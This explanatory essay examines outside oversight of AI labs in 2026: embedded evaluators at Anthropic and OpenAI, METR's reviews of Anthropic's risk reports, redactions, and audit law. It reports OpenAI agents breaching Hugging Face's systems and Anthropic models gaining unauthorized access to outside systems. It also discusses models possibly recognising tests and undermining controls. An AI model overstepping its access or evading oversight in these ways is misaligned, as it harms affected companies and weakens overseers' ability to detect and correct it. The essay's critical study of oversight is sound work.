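In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. They could examine seven questions that they and OpenAI had agreed on beforehand. They couldn't query the main model involved in the breach, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

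Six days may be enough to answer seven narrow questions. The fixed list of questions is a more serious limit, because the most important question often comes up only after investigators start reading. The ban on queries also matters, because records alone can't show whether the model would do the same thing again, which is usually what outsiders most want to know after an incident.

This and other incidents led to two months of public alarm. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised the same.

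### Evaluators inside the companies

METR staff started work at Anthropic in October, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with Transluce's at OpenAI. Its sources are Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and, for some of Anthropic's terms, press reports.

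| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six staff, on an ongoing basis | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, for six weeks from early December |
| Access | "Employee-like", including internal tools | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Money | Evaluators shouldn't depend on Anthropic financially or hold its shares; it supplies equipment and workspace | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
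| Scope | Safety practices, incidents, models and training, under Amodei's pledge | OpenAI's own alignment tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI reads the report first and can request redactions |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls the text but can't publish results about internal-only models |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the equipment, the workspace and the right to redact. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) focuses on the lack of a veto. Anthropic's terms differ among its independent evaluators, with SecureBio and Accenture getting less access and more limited rights to publish than METR. OpenAI can ask its assessors to delay publication as well as to redact, according to its *Our first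 phase of embedded assessments*.

The other three pilots at OpenAI differ from Transluce's. Apollo Research has six people there for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes their task as finding out whether models try to undermine OpenAI's controls and whether anyone could detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. OpenAI chose the run, and METR sets its own priorities within it.

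Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, observes that this looks a lot like contract work. Outsiders shouldn't count it as an audit, though that doesn't make it less useful to OpenAI.

Transluce said that its access was not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Von Arx said that employees "help you find your blind spots". If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation,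 which would probably deter employees from reporting anything embarrassing.

Apollo can also publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks, for example, Apollo would need evidence such as logs, or OpenAI's confirmation, to report it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits the conclusions. The rule guards against publishing rumours, but it gives OpenAI a say over evidence that evaluators get from its staff.

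OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more employees. These are reasonable points about a first attempt. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to reconcile with the purpose of the review. Evaluators went inside the companies largely because tests of released models don't show how unreleased ones behave. Transluce can examine at least one unreleased model, but it can publish results only about released ones. It will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company but is not a regulator. It can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee.

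Several of the agreements let evaluators explain publicly what conditions they worked under, a right that hardly any of the earlier auditors had. Apollo Research calls this *meta-transparency*. Transluce will list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Apollo's terms also bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. With these rights, readers at least learn that evidence is missing and whether it mattered, even though they still don't get the evidence itself.

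### How independent METR is

Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that bank regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because a bank supervisor is backed by a government, while METR has too few staff and only the authority that Anthropic gives it, which Anthropic can withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to step aside.

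METR can publish criticism of Anthropic, but it can't fine the company or stop a model's release, and better access doesn't change that. Social ties between the two organizations are also a concern, because refusing payment doesn't address them. Still, METR's reviews of Anthropic contain harsher criticism than most commissioned audits do.

METR also works at both companies, and it assessed four developers in the spring. This lets it compare them, but anything its methods miss could affect what the public learns about all of them. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

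### METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes regular reports on the dangers of its models, and METR has reviewed several of them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Anthropic based this on eight claims. One is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, abilities they could use to do serious harm unnoticed). Another is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is "very unlikely". A third is that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most other kinds of misalignment.

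The "very unlikely" conclusion rests on four weaker claims, two of them only "somewhat unlikely". Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they don't share a flaw. If each claim halved the odds of hidden misalignment and the four were independent, together they would cut the odds to a sixteenth of their original value. If all four depended on the same tests, and the model could recognise those tests, the true reduction might be closer to a half. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

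Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report far from adequate to confidently rule out misalignment, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

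The difference in reasons matters more than the agreement because it affects how long the conclusion holds. If the risk is low because the safeguards work, it may stay low when the next model arrives. But if it is low because the models can't yet do enough damage, the conclusion no longer holds once a much more capable model exists, and Anthropic released new models in November. A company could truthfully announce that an independent reviewer agreed with its assessment without telling readers how soon that conclusion might become outdated.

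METR's reviewers had read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Because the reviewers could compare both versions, this is rare direct evidence of what a public version can leave out, even if every sentence in it is true. A reader who notices that something is missing can't correct for it, because an omitted example might be reassuring, alarming or merely useful to a hacker.

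Jurkovic and colleagues call the review relatively lightweight. They based it solely on the internal report, so they assessed Anthropic's account of its monitoring without inspecting the monitoring itself. They had agreed to do the review before the October arrangement began. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but did neither. After Anthropic's feedback, METR made small changes, mostly to wording, and didn't change any conclusion. The veto is still a reason for caution, even though it wasn't used, because outsiders see only the reviews that companies allow to be published.

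In the spring, METR (2026) reviewed a February report in which Anthropic claimed that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR objected to the survey's small sample and its wording, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion, but only because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Anthropic planned to revise the report, and METR published its reviews of both the original and the expected revision. Readers can therefore see what changed, whereas the US inventories described earlier kept no such record.

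### A speed-up just below two

In November, METR published two documents on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. A company whose models help build better models could advance faster than anyone can check those models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic wrote about the speed-up in the public and private versions of its August report. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

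Factors of 1.2 and 1.97 are both "not yet 2", but a reader would worry much more about 1.97. This summary was misleading in a different way from the county's, which left out a group of applicants. It reported which side of the threshold the estimate fell on, but not how far from the threshold it was or how uncertain.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

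The public can't check that judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists which important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain. Another expert might therefore have interpreted the same evidence differently.

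Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". It had explained in October that some safety information could help malicious actors and that details of computing and training are commercially sensitive. The concern about acceleration has some merit even apart from Anthropic's profits, since publishing methods for faster research would make the underlying danger worse. But the same reason would justify redacting nearly everything that would show how fast the company is moving. Anthropic also had the right in this assessment to redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the narrow redactions it described in October. A fairly easy improvement would be to let a second evaluator or a government body read the unredacted evidence and state whether it reaches the same conclusion.

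Preparing material for an outside reviewer can itself uncover problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' test runs and disclosed three cases in which a model had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

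An initial filter flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed more closely, so Anthropic's models were checking records of other Anthropic models. Ghanem and Al-Bander's warning about shared blind spots applies here, and it could be useful to have another company's model repeat part of the scan.

### What the law requires

Companies have agreed to most of these reviews voluntarily. Goyal and colleagues cite recent laws in New York City, California and the European Union as signs of momentum towards mandatory audits and related assessments, but these laws have quite different requirements. New York City's hiring law, for example, requires nothing from the company that trained the language model used in a résumé scorer.

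As enacted in 2025, California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to use any. They also have to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Goyal and colleagues point out that the Hugging Face breach didn't count as one, because the definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. With its focus on the worst outcomes, the definition will exclude some incidents that show how those outcomes might happen.

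The 2024 text of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models and reduce serious risks. Developers may do the testing themselves, but a voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act calls for outside evaluators in many cases. The compulsory audits under the Digital Services Act don't cover model development.

Some U.S. federal bills would require audits of frontier developers. Companies including Anthropic have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators. A pledge can influence what companies do, as the pilots at OpenAI suggest, but it doesn't give evaluators who lose access a right to regain it.

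Congress was still debating a federal audit requirement in the autumn of 2026. The proposals included the Frontier Act and a draft from Anthropic that had leaked by October. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the draft stronger than the Frontier Act in some ways and weaker in others, but doubts it would be better than passing nothing because it would override so much state law. The value of a federal audit requirement could depend on this trade-off, since a weak national rule could prevent a state from adopting a stricter one.
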